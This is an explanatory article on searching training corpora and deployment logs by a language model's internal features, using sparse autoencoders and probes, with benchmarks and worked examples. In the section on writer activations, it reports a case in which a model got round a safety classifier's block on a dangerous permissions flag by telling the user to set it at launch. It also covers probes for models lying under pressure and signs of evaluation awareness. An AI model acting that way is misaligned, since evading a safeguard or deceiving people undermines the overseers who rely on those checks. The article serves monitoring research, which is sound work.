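# Searching deployment logs and training corpora by internal feature activations

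## What does it mean to search text by a model's internal activations?

Activation-based search finds documents in a large body of text by the concepts a language model represents while processing them. A program runs each document through the model, records some of the numbers the model computes along the way, and ranks or flags the document based on patterns in those numbers. AI developers and researchers use it to search training data and transcripts from deployed models.

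Deployment logs and training corpora are far too large to read. The pretraining pool of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, holds about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*. By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. The few items that matter often share no vocabulary. For example, early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigated the cause using a tool that turns the model's internal numbers into written descriptions. The idea that the user's first language was not English recurred in the descriptions, which led the researchers to faulty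 training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. A keyword search would not find these pairs, because each half is ordinary text. A language detector would have found them quickly, but nobody knew to run one.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers, typically thousands long, called an activation. Each layer updates this list using the tokens that came before. Halfway up the stack, the activation for "bank" in a text about rivers differs from the one in a text about mortgages because the earlier words have changed it.

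Individual entries of an activation are hard to interpret because one neuron in a language model tends to encode many concepts at once (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Most work in the field therefore looks at directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model can represent more concepts than its activations have entries, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction that tends to be active when a particular concept is present.

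Some features are surprisingly abstract. Templeton and colleagues found one that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on a division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. No list of keywords could pick out the same text. Another feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it.

To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

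a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the activation. The matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and multiplying it by x gives a raw score for each feature. The vector b_enc shifts the scores, and σ is usually the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, a, lists the strength of every feature at that token. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector b_dec. Training adjusts the matrices and vectors to make this quantity small:

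‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from x. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the features and multiplies the total by a constant λ, so every active feature adds to the penalty. Without a constraint like this, an autoencoder with more features than x has entries could copy x, and its features might not mean anything. Peng and colleagues explain the intuition behind the penalty, which is that a whole corpus covers a vast number of concepts but one sentence contains very few. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths, setting the rest to zero.

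Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A search that uses only the features misses any information in the unexplained part.

### How features get their labels

The features of a trained SAE are numbered but not named. There can be millions of them, too many to inspect by hand, so a second language model writes a short label for each. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of general text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave an explainer model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and asked what the passages had in common.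 A scorer model then used the label to predict which of a set of new passages activated the feature. This treats the label as a classifier whose errors can be counted. Writing labels for a million features this way would cost about $200.

A feature's label depends on which passages are used to write it. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages with the strongest response, the labels were specific but missed much of what the feature responded to. Sampling evenly across all strengths made some labels too vague to be useful. A label is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about a feature, and errors in labels carry over to any search that uses them to select features.

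### A worked example

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use labelled features as a search index. Their SAE, from the company Goodfire, works on layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and has 65,536 features, of which 61,521 had labels. (Jiang and colleagues suspect that the gap reflects Goodfire's removal of many harmful features, which is awkward for anyone searching for harm.)

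A small example with invented numbers shows the steps, using three texts of four tokens each and an SAE with four features. Each cell lists one feature's strength at the four tokens in order, followed by the maximum.

| Text | Praise for the reader | Flattery as a topic | Writers and writing | Times and schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flattery corrupts young writers" | 0.6, 0, 0, 0; max 0.6 | 5.2, 3.1, 0, 0; max 5.2 | 0, 0, 0.9, 4.4; max 4.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0; max 0 |
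| "What a brilliant question" | 0, 0, 4.8, 5.5; max 5.5 | 0, 0, 0.7, 0.4; max 0.7 | 0, 0, 0, 0; max 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0; max 0 |
| "Trains leave at nine" | 0, 0, 0, 0; max 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0; max 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0; max 0 | 0.8, 2.9, 3.0, 4.7; max 4.7 |

Taking the maximum is one form of pooling, which combines the values of many tokens into one score or vector for the whole text. Each text is now a row of four numbers with readable names. If a user searches for "responses that flatter the user", the program compares the query with the feature labels and gives "praise for the reader" a weight of 0.9 and "flattery as a topic" a weight of 0.1. The first text scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 5.2 = 1.06, the second scores 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 5.02, and the third scores zero. The text about the brilliant question correctly ranks first. A search for the word "flattery" would have returned only the sentence about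 young writers, which mentions flattery but doesn't flatter anyone.

If the program swaps the two weights, the sentence about young writers scores 4.74 and the brilliant question scores 1.18, which reverses their order. The ranking therefore depends heavily on picking the right features, and the program picks them using only their labels.

### Probes

With an SAE, the features come first and somebody looks for the useful ones afterwards. A probe begins with the concept. A researcher collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, runs both through the model, and trains a small classifier on the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 paper on detectors for Google's models, credits linear probes to Alain and Bengio in 2016. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines the simplest kind as follows, for a text of n tokens with activations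 x₁ to xₙ:

score = (1/n) Σ wᵀxⱼ

Training a probe finds a vector w. A text's score is the average of how far its activations point along w. The vector w is a direction, like an SAE feature, but a probe needs labelled examples in advance and covers one concept, whereas a single SAE provides tens of thousands of directions without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand.

A detector can be trained with only a few positive examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam detectors on one to ten spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. With so few positives, including the additional ordinary emails helped on average. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, as they point out, so the result may not carry over to subtle misbehaviour. They also tested a hybrid method, which selects the 1,024 SAE features that differ most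 between spam and ordinary emails and trains a linear probe on them.

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs and probes suit different jobs. A probe, which is a classifier trained on the raw activations, has an advantage when the concept is known beforehand, because an SAE's reconstruction holds less information than the original activation. When nobody can name the concept, there is nothing to train a probe on, and an SAE's long list of features is more useful.

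### What text, and whose activations

Training corpora come in several forms. Pretraining text is by far the largest. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and other sources before later training stages. Fine-tuning examples pair a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. Each preference pair contains a better response and a worse one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 procedure, used 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Reinforcement-learning transcripts record a model's own attempts at tasks, which training encourages or discourages according to their scores.

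Deployment logs record a released model's conversations and working sessions. People search them to find out what the model did, and they search training corpora to find out what a model might learn or where it learned something. Reinforcement-learning transcripts serve both purposes because they are training data that the model wrote itself.

For any of these texts, the searcher must choose which model's activations to use. The simplest choice is to run every text through one fixed reader model, whoever wrote the text, and use the reader's features as tags. Jiang and colleagues need only one reader and its SAE, even for responses from a dozen other models. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Google's Gemma 3 as the reader. The researchers cut each transcript into overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens, ran them through Gemma, and kept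 up to 100 of the most active features per token, out of about 262,000.

The alternative is to use the activations of the model that wrote the text. The developer doesn't need to have saved them, because running the full transcript through the same model again reproduces them almost exactly. Only these activations can show something that the model represented but did not write down. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model) describes such a case. A safety classifier had blocked the model from putting a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model acknowledged the block, then planned to leave the flag out and add a comment advising the user to set it at launch. While it wrote out this plan, features for evasion and secrecy became active, although the text mentioned neither. A second tool, which describes activations in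 words, indicated that the model represented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interpreted the features as tracking the circumvention itself, not as a sign that the model represented it as wrong.

A separate reader model might well have activated similar features on that comment, since an attentive person would also recognise the workaround. But a reader's features are evidence about how the text reads. The difference between reader and writer is clearer with lying, because the same false answer can be a mistake or a lie. For their second task, Tyagi and Heimersheim used the MASK benchmark, which first asks a model neutral questions to establish what it represents as true, then pressures it to answer otherwise. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B during its own dishonest answers, and kept only questions it had answered correctly without that pressure. Another model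 reading the same answers has no access to what Llama represented as true.

A finding made with access to a model's activations may still have come from the text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested tools that describe activations in words, and found tasks on which the descriptions seemed to add nothing to what a model could work out from the input text. A claim about hidden content therefore needs a comparison with a method that uses only the text. It also needs an indirect check, because nobody can observe a model's unstated beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, checked their readings of evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model represents its situation as a test. They found these signs more often in test transcripts than in real traffic, and less often after they rewrote the tests to look more realistic. This is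 reasonable evidence that the readings track something real, but it does not show that any single reading is correct.

### The rival methods

Keyword search returns the texts that contain given words. BM25, the standard formula for ranking the results, scores a text by how often the query's words occur in it, gives rare words more weight, and corrects for length. Dense embedding search summarises each text's meaning as a vector and returns the texts whose vectors are closest to the query's. The individual dimensions of these vectors have no readable meaning. A trained text classifier learns from labelled examples to sort texts by their wording. An LLM judge is a language model that reads a text and scores it against a written description. It needs no training examples, but it has to read every text again for each new question.

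Developers already use several of these methods on real corpora. In preparing the academic PDFs for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed documents in which spam and search-engine keywords made up more than 0.4% of the words. They prompted Gemma 3 to look for sensitive personal information on each document's first page, as part of a step that removed 4.9% of the remaining documents. They then used a trained classifier to sort the rest into 24 topics. Activation-based search needs to improve on tools like these to be worth using, and they already do well when the property is a topic or has a typical vocabulary.

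Dense embeddings do less well when the search is for how a text behaves. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the dense embeddings that Jiang and colleagues tested returned a text about such loops, with the line "The context memory is getting corrupted". Their SAE features returned a text that was itself stuck in a loop, with the words "de la peur et de la peur et". This example is hand-picked, but it shows the same difference between topic and behaviour as the two sentences about flattery.

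### Precision, recall and false positives

Three numbers measure how well a search separates the texts that have a property from those that lack it. Precision is the share of flagged texts that have the property. Recall is the share of texts with the property that the search flags. The false-positive rate is the share of texts without the property that the search flags.

When a behaviour is rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones. Suppose 100 out of 10 million transcripts show some dangerous behaviour, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It finds 90 of the 100 but also flags about 100,000 harmless transcripts, so its precision is below 0.1%. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, it could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless transcripts. Reviewers can measure precision by reading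 the flagged transcripts. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many cases remain in the unflagged transcripts, so researchers usually estimate it on smaller collections in which they have labelled every text or planted the cases themselves.

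## How is a corpus searched for a property named in advance?

The simplest search starts from a property someone can already describe, such as "the model switches languages within a response". Jiang and colleagues built a pipeline for such queries and tested it against other search methods. The pipeline does part of its work once per corpus and the rest for each query.

### Indexing the corpus

Indexing turns each document into a row of feature strengths. A program runs the document through the reader model, encodes each token's activation with the SAE, and keeps each feature's maximum across the document. Nick and Lily, the paper's two first authors, write in a blog post about the project that an average of 121 features are active per token, a tiny fraction of the total. Goodfire's service accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so the researchers used only texts shorter than that. Longer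 transcripts would have to be split.

The rows form a table with one column per feature. Most entries are zero, so the program stores only the nonzero ones. PyPI's *InterpEmbed* page, which documents the researchers' software for these steps, suggests saving the table and reloading it later, because computing the activations takes the most computation. The software can list the documents in which a given feature is strongest and mark the tokens on which it was active, so a reviewer can see why a document ranked high. The same table can also be used to compare datasets without a query.

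### From a query to a ranking

The program first converts the query and all the feature labels into dense embeddings, and picks the features whose labels are closest in meaning to the query. A language model then discards the irrelevant candidates and ranks the rest. Its prompt defines a relevant feature as one "likely to appear in a text that fulfills the query". For a query about responses stuck in a loop, a feature for discussions of software bugs might be similar in meaning but unlikely to appear in the looping responses themselves. Skipping the language model step saves money but lowers the scores slightly. The model reads only labels, so its cost per query does not grow with the corpus.

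Finally, the program scores each document d by a weighted sum over the set S of selected features:

score(d) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(d), for i in S

Here vᵢ(d) is the stored maximum of feature i in the document, and wᵢ is the feature's weight. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how evenly the weights spread over the selected features. Jiang and colleagues describe the weighting only in words, but a standard formula that behaves this way is the softmax:

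wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/T)

where rᵢ is a number for how relevant feature i is. Suppose two features have relevance 0.9 and 0.7. At T = 0.01 the more relevant one gets practically all the weight. At T = 0.2 the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and at T = 1.5 they are 0.53 and 0.47.

Relying on a single feature (T = 0.01) gave poor results on every collection the researchers tried. Nick and Lily attribute this to noisy labels and to most features being narrower than any query. In this SAE, 537 features share the label "Offensive request from the user", and a search that used only one of them would probably miss most of what the others respond to.

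### Queries by example

If a property is easier to show than to describe, a search can start from an example. In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report that the company's researchers typically begin with a transcript in which a model did something concerning, identify the important features active in it, and use those features to monitor other transcripts. Choosing the features is the hard part, because even a short transcript produces thousands to millions of feature values, many of which reflect syntax or word choice.

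Contrastive pairs narrow the choice. A researcher takes two texts that differ in one concept, runs both through the reader model, and keeps the features whose strengths differ most. Whatever the texts share, such as their topic, largely cancels out. Anthropic used contrastive prompts in this way to isolate groups of features for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, although Der and colleagues describe the success of such workarounds as varying. With several examples on each side, the researcher can compare frequencies instead:

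difference for feature i = (share of bad examples with i active) − (share of ordinary examples with i active)

Paired texts isolate a concept only if they differ in nothing else. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, a model answered the same questions in several tones, and the program looked for the features that distinguished each tone. For the "organized" tone, the top three included one for question-and-answer transitions in educational content and one labelled "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms". The model had been told to structure its answers in that tone as a FAQ. A search using these features would probably return FAQs, whether or not they were well organised.

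### The retrieval benchmark

Jiang and colleagues tested natural-language queries on six collections of 10,000 texts each. Two hold user prompts and model responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The others hold reasoning traces by the model DeepSeek-R1, documents from the Pile (a public pretraining corpus), abstracts of biology papers, and short stories from Reddit. The researchers wrote 30 to 50 queries by hand for each collection. Examples include searches for prompts that try to trick a model into bypassing its safety filters, reasoning traces that consider an edge case, documents with pop-up advertisements, abstracts that report negative results, and stories about a character with memory loss.

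An LLM judge decided which texts satisfied which queries, and its verdicts serve as the correct answers. The scores therefore measure agreement with an LLM judge. They can show that a search comes close to such a judge without having one read every text, but not that the search is more accurate than the judge.

The researchers compared the SAE with several kinds of baseline:

- **Dense embeddings.** The researchers used embedding models from OpenAI and Google.
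- **Instruction-tuned embeddings.** Qwen3-Embedding-8B works similarly, but also receives an instruction to retrieve texts that have the property in the query.
- **BM25 with query expansion.** A language model lists words and phrases likely to occur in matching texts, and BM25 searches for them.
- **Dense embeddings with query expansion.** A language model writes short example phrases that show the property. The program ranks the texts by closeness to each phrase and merges the rankings.

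The main measure is average precision, which rewards a ranking for placing relevant texts early. For a set R of relevant texts, it is

AP = (1/|R|) Σₖ P(k) · rel(k)

where P(k) is the precision among the first k results and rel(k) is 1 if result k is relevant and 0 otherwise. If there are two relevant texts and they come first and fourth, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Mean average precision (MAP) is the average over all queries.

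The strongest baseline was OpenAI's embeddings with query expansion. The table shows the MAP for this baseline, the SAE, and the two combined.

| Collection | OpenAI embeddings with expansion | SAE features | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
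| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The SAE does clearly better on three collections, clearly worse on one and about the same on two. Its average score over all six is slightly higher, at 0.438 compared with 0.416 for the other method. The researchers chose the settings for both methods (18 example phrases, and T = 0.2) based on average scores on these same collections, so both might do a little worse on a new corpus.

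Combining the two rankings raises the average to 0.492, a bigger gain than switching from embeddings to features. The SAE ranked the relevant texts in a more distinctive order than the other methods, so its ranking adds information to theirs. The SAE did better alone only on reasoning traces.

When a language model read the top 50 combined results and reordered them, at least 92% of the first ten were relevant on every collection except reasoning traces, where 63% were. Reordering hardly changed mean average precision (MAP), since it cannot bring up relevant texts from below the top 50. The search therefore works much better for a developer who wants a few good examples of a behaviour than for one who wants every case. A collection of 10,000 texts is also too small to test a search for something that occurs once in 100,000.

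### Text unlike the SAE's training data

In the table, the SAE's largest leads over the embeddings are on reasoning traces and short stories. Its one clear loss is on chatbot prompts, which closely resemble the million chatbot conversations Goodfire trained it on. These results don't clearly support Jiang and colleagues' report that the SAE works better on text similar to its training data.

When the researchers relabelled all the features using examples from the Pile and from chatbot conversations, scores improved on collections similar to those sources. They also measured how well the activity of 100 features with their original labels matched an LLM judge's reading of those labels. The match was about as good on the Pile and on biology abstracts as on chatbot responses. But this check covered only features active in more than 10% of the documents, so it provides little evidence about the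 rare features that matter most in a search for rare behaviour.

With Google's smaller Gemma 2 models as readers, adding features to the SAE improved retrieval more than using a larger reader did. The smallest SAE, with about 16,000 features, had no label containing "Croatian" or "Slavic", so a search for Croatian text would have had no obvious feature to use.

### Which queries succeed

The averages hide large differences between queries. The next table shows some of the SAE's biggest gains and losses in average precision against the same baseline, with the label of the top feature for each query.

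| Property (collection) | Top feature's label | OpenAI embeddings with expansion | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes languages (prompts) | "User's turn to speak in multi-language conversations" | 0.235 | 0.810 |
| Repetitive or stuck in a loop (responses) | "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop" | 0.129 | 0.532 |
| Question-and-answer format (the Pile) | "Question-and-answer sequences in dialogue" | 0.513 | 0.945 |
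| Requests a fictional story (prompts) | A user "requesting creative generation or writing" | 0.719 | 0.110 |
| Brief (responses) | "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses" | 0.657 | 0.434 |
| Angry or hostile language (the Pile) | "Aggressive or hostile actions being actively carried out" | 0.462 | 0.176 |
| Sexually explicit (the Pile) | "Sexually explicit erotic narrative passages" | 0.436 | 0.063 |

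For the query about loops, plain dense embeddings returned a text about corrupted memory. With query expansion, the language model wrote sensible example phrases, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times, but the top result was "Grass is green", which matches their meaning but repeats nothing. The top three SAE features all had labels about repetitive loops, and the results included a recipe that listed the same diced tomato again and again.

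Some of the losses occur because the labels only roughly match the queries. A feature for instructions that request brevity need not be active on a brief answer, and hostile actions are different from hostile language. In these cases a user could read the labels and choose different features by hand. The failures on fictional stories and sexually explicit text are harder to explain, because the top labels fit the queries well. The features may be narrower than their labels suggest, and Goodfire's removal of many harmful features may also contribute to the failure on explicit text. Since a search can fail even when the labels fit, a developer should test a query on known examples before trusting an empty result.

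### How pooling changes the results

The pooling method determines whether a search favours a brief, strong instance of a property or a weak but constant one. Suppose a 1,000-token response contains one flattering sentence, and a flattery feature has strength 5 on ten tokens in that sentence and zero elsewhere. Another response of the same length is mildly flattering throughout, with strength 0.4 on every token. Maximum pooling gives scores of 5 and 0.4, so the first response ranks higher. Mean pooling gives 0.05 and 0.4, which reverses the order.

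Nick and Lily told a reader that they used the maximum because they cared about the largest extent to which a property appears in a text. They had not thoroughly tested alternatives, and noted that another method would be better for distinguishing a short text with one instance from a long text with many. Maximum pooling suits a search for a single bad act in a long transcript because the ordinary text around the act, however long, doesn't change the score. They suspect this is why the SAE did so well on long reasoning traces. The disadvantage is that one misleading token is enough to flag a document, so longer documents are more likely to be flagged by mistake.

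When searching for something the model did, it makes sense to pool activations only over the assistant's turns. Otherwise, a user's harmful request can raise the score of a conversation in which the model refused. This doesn't fully remove the user's influence, because activations in the assistant's turns also carry information from the user's earlier text.

Mean pooling runs the SAE on every token and then averages the feature strengths. Der and colleagues instead average the activations of all the tokens in one user or assistant turn, then train a turn-averaged SAE to reconstruct that average. If 100 features are active per input, a 500-token turn produces 50,000 values to inspect with an ordinary SAE and 100 with a turn-averaged one.

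They trained one SAE of each kind on activations from halfway through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and compared the two on a wrong answer to a puzzle. A user had asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model had answered 95 instead of 88. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned incorrect answers in number puzzles, which is far more useful to someone searching for mistakes. The improvement held on turns up to 150 times longer than the training average.

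Averaging over a turn loses detail, however. Der and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the features of one turn and asked it to identify that turn among ten random ones. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often correspond to specific words in the text. When asked which set described a turn more completely, Claude chose the turn-averaged set 77% of the time. This suggests using turn averages to search for the general character of a response and ordinary features for a particular detail, although neither test measured retrieval directly.

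In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) also find that ordinary SAEs are biased towards shallow, token-specific features. They propose an SAE that uses the sequence of the text.

### Features in an ordinary search index

Search engines avoid scanning every document by using an inverted index. For each word, the index lists the documents that contain it, so a query reads only the lists for its own words. SAE features fit the same structure because each feature is active in only some documents. The feature's number replaces the word, and its pooled strength replaces the word count.

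Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, put this into practice. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on models built for search, allowing 16 active features per token, which took under two hours on one graphics processor. To index a text, they add up each feature's strength over all the tokens and take the square root. The sum did slightly but consistently better than the maximum, probably because it also counts repeated weak activity. They then rank documents with BM25:

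score(q, d) = Σⱼ wⱼ(q) · IDF(j) · wⱼ(d)(k₁ + 1) / (wⱼ(d) + k₁(1 − b + b·|d|/avgdl))

IDF(j) = log((N − n(j) + 0.5) / (n(j) + 0.5))

Here wⱼ(q) and wⱼ(d) are the strengths of feature j in the query and the document. N is the number of documents, and n(j) is the number in which feature j is active. The document's length is |d|, and the average document length is avgdl. The constant k₁ limits how much a very high strength can add to the score, and b sets how strongly the formula corrects for length.

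The IDF term gives more weight to rare features. In a corpus of 10,000 documents, a feature active in 50 of them gets a weight of about 5.3, and one active in 2,000 gets about 1.4. This reduces the influence of features for punctuation and common syntax without anyone having to identify them. The length correction offsets the advantage long documents get from summing over more tokens.

This method outperformed the usual comparison of dense embeddings on standard search benchmarks for both single-vector models that Clavié and colleagues tested. Their system runs the query text through the model and the SAE, so no feature needs a label. A known bad transcript could also serve as the query. To search for a property described in words, a developer could replace wⱼ(q) with the weights from label matching.

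Clavié and colleagues regard training for search as necessary to their method, so their ranking results may not carry over to a chat model's SAE. The storage format should still carry over, because the index needs only feature numbers and strengths, which any standard BM25 program that accepts a custom vocabulary can store.

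## Can the method find problems nobody thought to look for?

Every search described so far starts from a description or an example of the target, but for some problems developers have neither. Few would think to check whether a model flatters people specifically about physics, or whether it repeats a stock phrase when a maths problem has several parts. An SAE's features exist before anyone asks a question, so a program can compare all of them and list the ones that stand out.

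Peng and colleagues, who recommend SAEs for concepts nobody can name, were responding to a series of results in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting known concepts and at steering (changing what a model writes by altering its activations). Those results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues accept the results, but point out that all of these tasks start with a given concept, whereas discovery has to produce one, as when someone asks which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it.

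They also argue that errors matter less in discovery than in detection. Suppose a feature is active on only half of the headlines about protests. A detector based on it would miss the other half, but discovery only requires the feature to suggest that protests might matter. A person or an LLM judge can then label every headline for protests and test the idea without using the feature again.

### Comparing datasets

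The simplest discovery procedure applies the frequency difference used for contrastive examples to whole datasets. For each feature i, a program computes

dᵢ = fᵢ(A) − max(fᵢ(B₁), …, fᵢ(Bₙ))

where A is the dataset of interest, B₁ to Bₙ are the others, and fᵢ is the share of a dataset's documents in which the feature is active. If a feature is active in 60% of one model's responses and in 15% and 40% of two other models' responses, its difference is 20 percentage points. Taking the maximum means that a feature scores well only if it is more common in A than in every other dataset.

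Jiang and colleagues take up to 200 features with the largest differences, ignoring any below 3 points, and write new labels for them based on the texts being analysed. A language model merges overlapping labels into at most ten hypotheses. An LLM judge then checks every response for each hypothesised property, and a hypothesis counts as valid if the frequencies it finds differ by more than 1 point.

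They used this to compare several chatbots on 1,000 prompts. Grok-4 asked users for more context 46 points more often than the next model, GPT-5. Responses from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, contained corrupted characters 35 points more often than any other model's, a fault that nobody would write a query for.

For comparison, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the responses to each prompt side by side and note the differences, then either summarise or cluster its notes. Neither version listed the corrupted characters, but the clustering version found that Grok-4 tends to end with an invitation to continue, which was also the SAE's largest difference for that model. Some of the SAE's advantage came from more specific wording. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the SAE led to the hypothesis that responses open with phrases such as "Of course!", which was confirmed with a difference of 51 points.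 The clustering version's hypothesis, about engaging or appreciative opening remarks, showed a difference of only 13 points.

The advantage mostly disappears when there are only two datasets to compare. The SAE's hypotheses then passed the judge's check about as often as the baselines' did. In a test with known answers, GPT-5 simply described how two sets of texts differed, and scored 0.90 out of 1 on film genres, compared with 0.75 for the SAE. The two scored about the same on changes of tone.

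The SAE did use fewer tokens to generate its hypotheses:

| Comparison | SAE | LLM with summaries | LLM with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several chatbots | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| Two related models | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| One model with and without an added system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

This is the basis for Jiang and colleagues' claim that the SAE method costs 2 to 8 times less than the LLM method. The saving is largest when comparing several chatbots, because the SAE processes each response once and reuses the result in every comparison, while the LLM has to process the responses again. The ratio only roughly reflects the difference in money, since the price per token varies by model, and checking the hypotheses with a judge costs extra under either method.

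### Finding features that occur together

A second procedure needs only one dataset. It finds pairs of features that occur in the same documents more often than chance would predict, which can expose biases or odd patterns in training data. The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))] / (−log P(i, j))

Here P(i) is the share of documents in which feature i is active, and P(i, j) is the share in which both i and j are active. If the features are independent, the fraction inside the first logarithm is 1 and the NPMI is 0. If neither is ever active without the other, the NPMI is 1.

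Suppose that in 1,000 documents one feature is active in 12, another in 15, and both in 10. Chance would give about 0.18 shared documents, and the NPMI is 0.87. If two common features are each active in 500 documents and occur together in 300, they overlap in 50 more documents than chance predicts, but their NPMI is only 0.15. The measure therefore suits rare patterns, as long as the two features nearly always occur together.

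Most feature pairs with a high NPMI are uninteresting, such as a feature for dogs and one for pets. Jiang and colleagues therefore converted the labels into dense embeddings and kept only pairs with dissimilar labels. On real data, they required an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2. They also removed features for syntax, and pairs that were active on the same or neighbouring tokens, because these are often two features for one concept. Their labelled features form about 1.9 billion possible pairs, so without strict filters there would be too many results to read.

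The procedure was tested on 990 documents from the Pile plus ten generated texts with unusual combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, or the rules of baseball explained in slang. The SAE recovered the combinations. An LLM asked to list correlations in the same documents found them when the documents were in some orders and missed them in others, even with the randomness in its output turned off. In a larger test, the LLM read 10,000 documents in ten batches. When 0.5% of the documents were planted, it found the Croatian pattern in two of the ten batches and the baseball pattern in four.

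The scoring somewhat favored the SAE. A pair counted as a recovery if it passed the filters and its labels contained certain keywords, which for Croatian included "Russian" and "Slavic". Someone who didn't know the answer would still have to notice it among the other candidates that passed. The LLM, by contrast, could list at most ten correlations per batch.

### A stock phrase in Tulu 3

Jiang and colleagues then looked for correlations between prompts and responses in the fine-tuning data of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B. In a sample of 10,000 examples, features for maths, lists and the typesetting language LaTeX in the prompt correlated with features for hope in the response. Reading the examples showed that many responses to maths prompts contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which explained this strange combination.

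The researchers then tested whether Tulu 3 had learned the habit and what triggered it. They compared parts of the dataset and listed five prompt properties that might trigger the phrase, then wrote new prompts that varied these properties and gave them to the model. It used the phrase mainly when a problem had several parts and involved a character. These properties also triggered the phrase in some coding questions, although the correlation had been found in maths. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used the phrase.

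The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that had generated the training examples. It is harmless, and a text search could have found it if anyone had suspected it, but nobody had. The 100 correlations that the LLM baseline proposed for the same data did not include it. The experiment with new prompts is stronger evidence than a judge's opinion because it tested the trained model's behavior.

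### What changed during a reinforcement-learning run

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to change over time. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. The model improved in only one of the two training runs. Together the runs produced 6,400 game records of about 50,000 tokens each. The researchers sampled 900 records from each run and did most of their analysis on those from the successful run.

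For each feature, they pooled its strength over the model's own turns in a game and measured how strongly that value correlated with the training step. Single features were often too narrow to be interesting, so a language model grouped those with similar labels into "meta-features". One meta-feature combined four features, including one for empires and one for royal titles. Its activity rose as the model took on the persona of Napoleon, and those two features increased sharply at step 13 of 25.

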